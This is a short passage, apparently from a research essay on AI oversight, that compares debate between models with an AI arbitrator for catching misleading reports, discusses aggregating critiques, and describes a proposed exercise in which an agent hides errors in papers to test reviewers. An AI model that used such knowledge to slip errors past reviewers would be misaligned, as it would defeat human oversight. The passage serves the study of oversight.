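Debate is therefore better for finding a fault that is easy to confirm once someone points it out. It helps less with the remaining question of whether the report is misleading, because Bob would say it is even if it weren't. An arbitrator might do better on that question, if developers had compared its rulings with those of experts on similar reports.

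The two can also be combined by giving an arbitrator critiques from several models. In a follow-up to Arcadia Alignment's experiments, Jacob Pfau found that averaging a judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little in most settings. He estimates that this kind of aggregation beats simple majority voting by about 20 percentage points.

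Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that could compare these arrangements directly. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. Since the first team knows where the errors are, it could count how many each method of review misses, including any that the debaters and the arbitrator all overlook.
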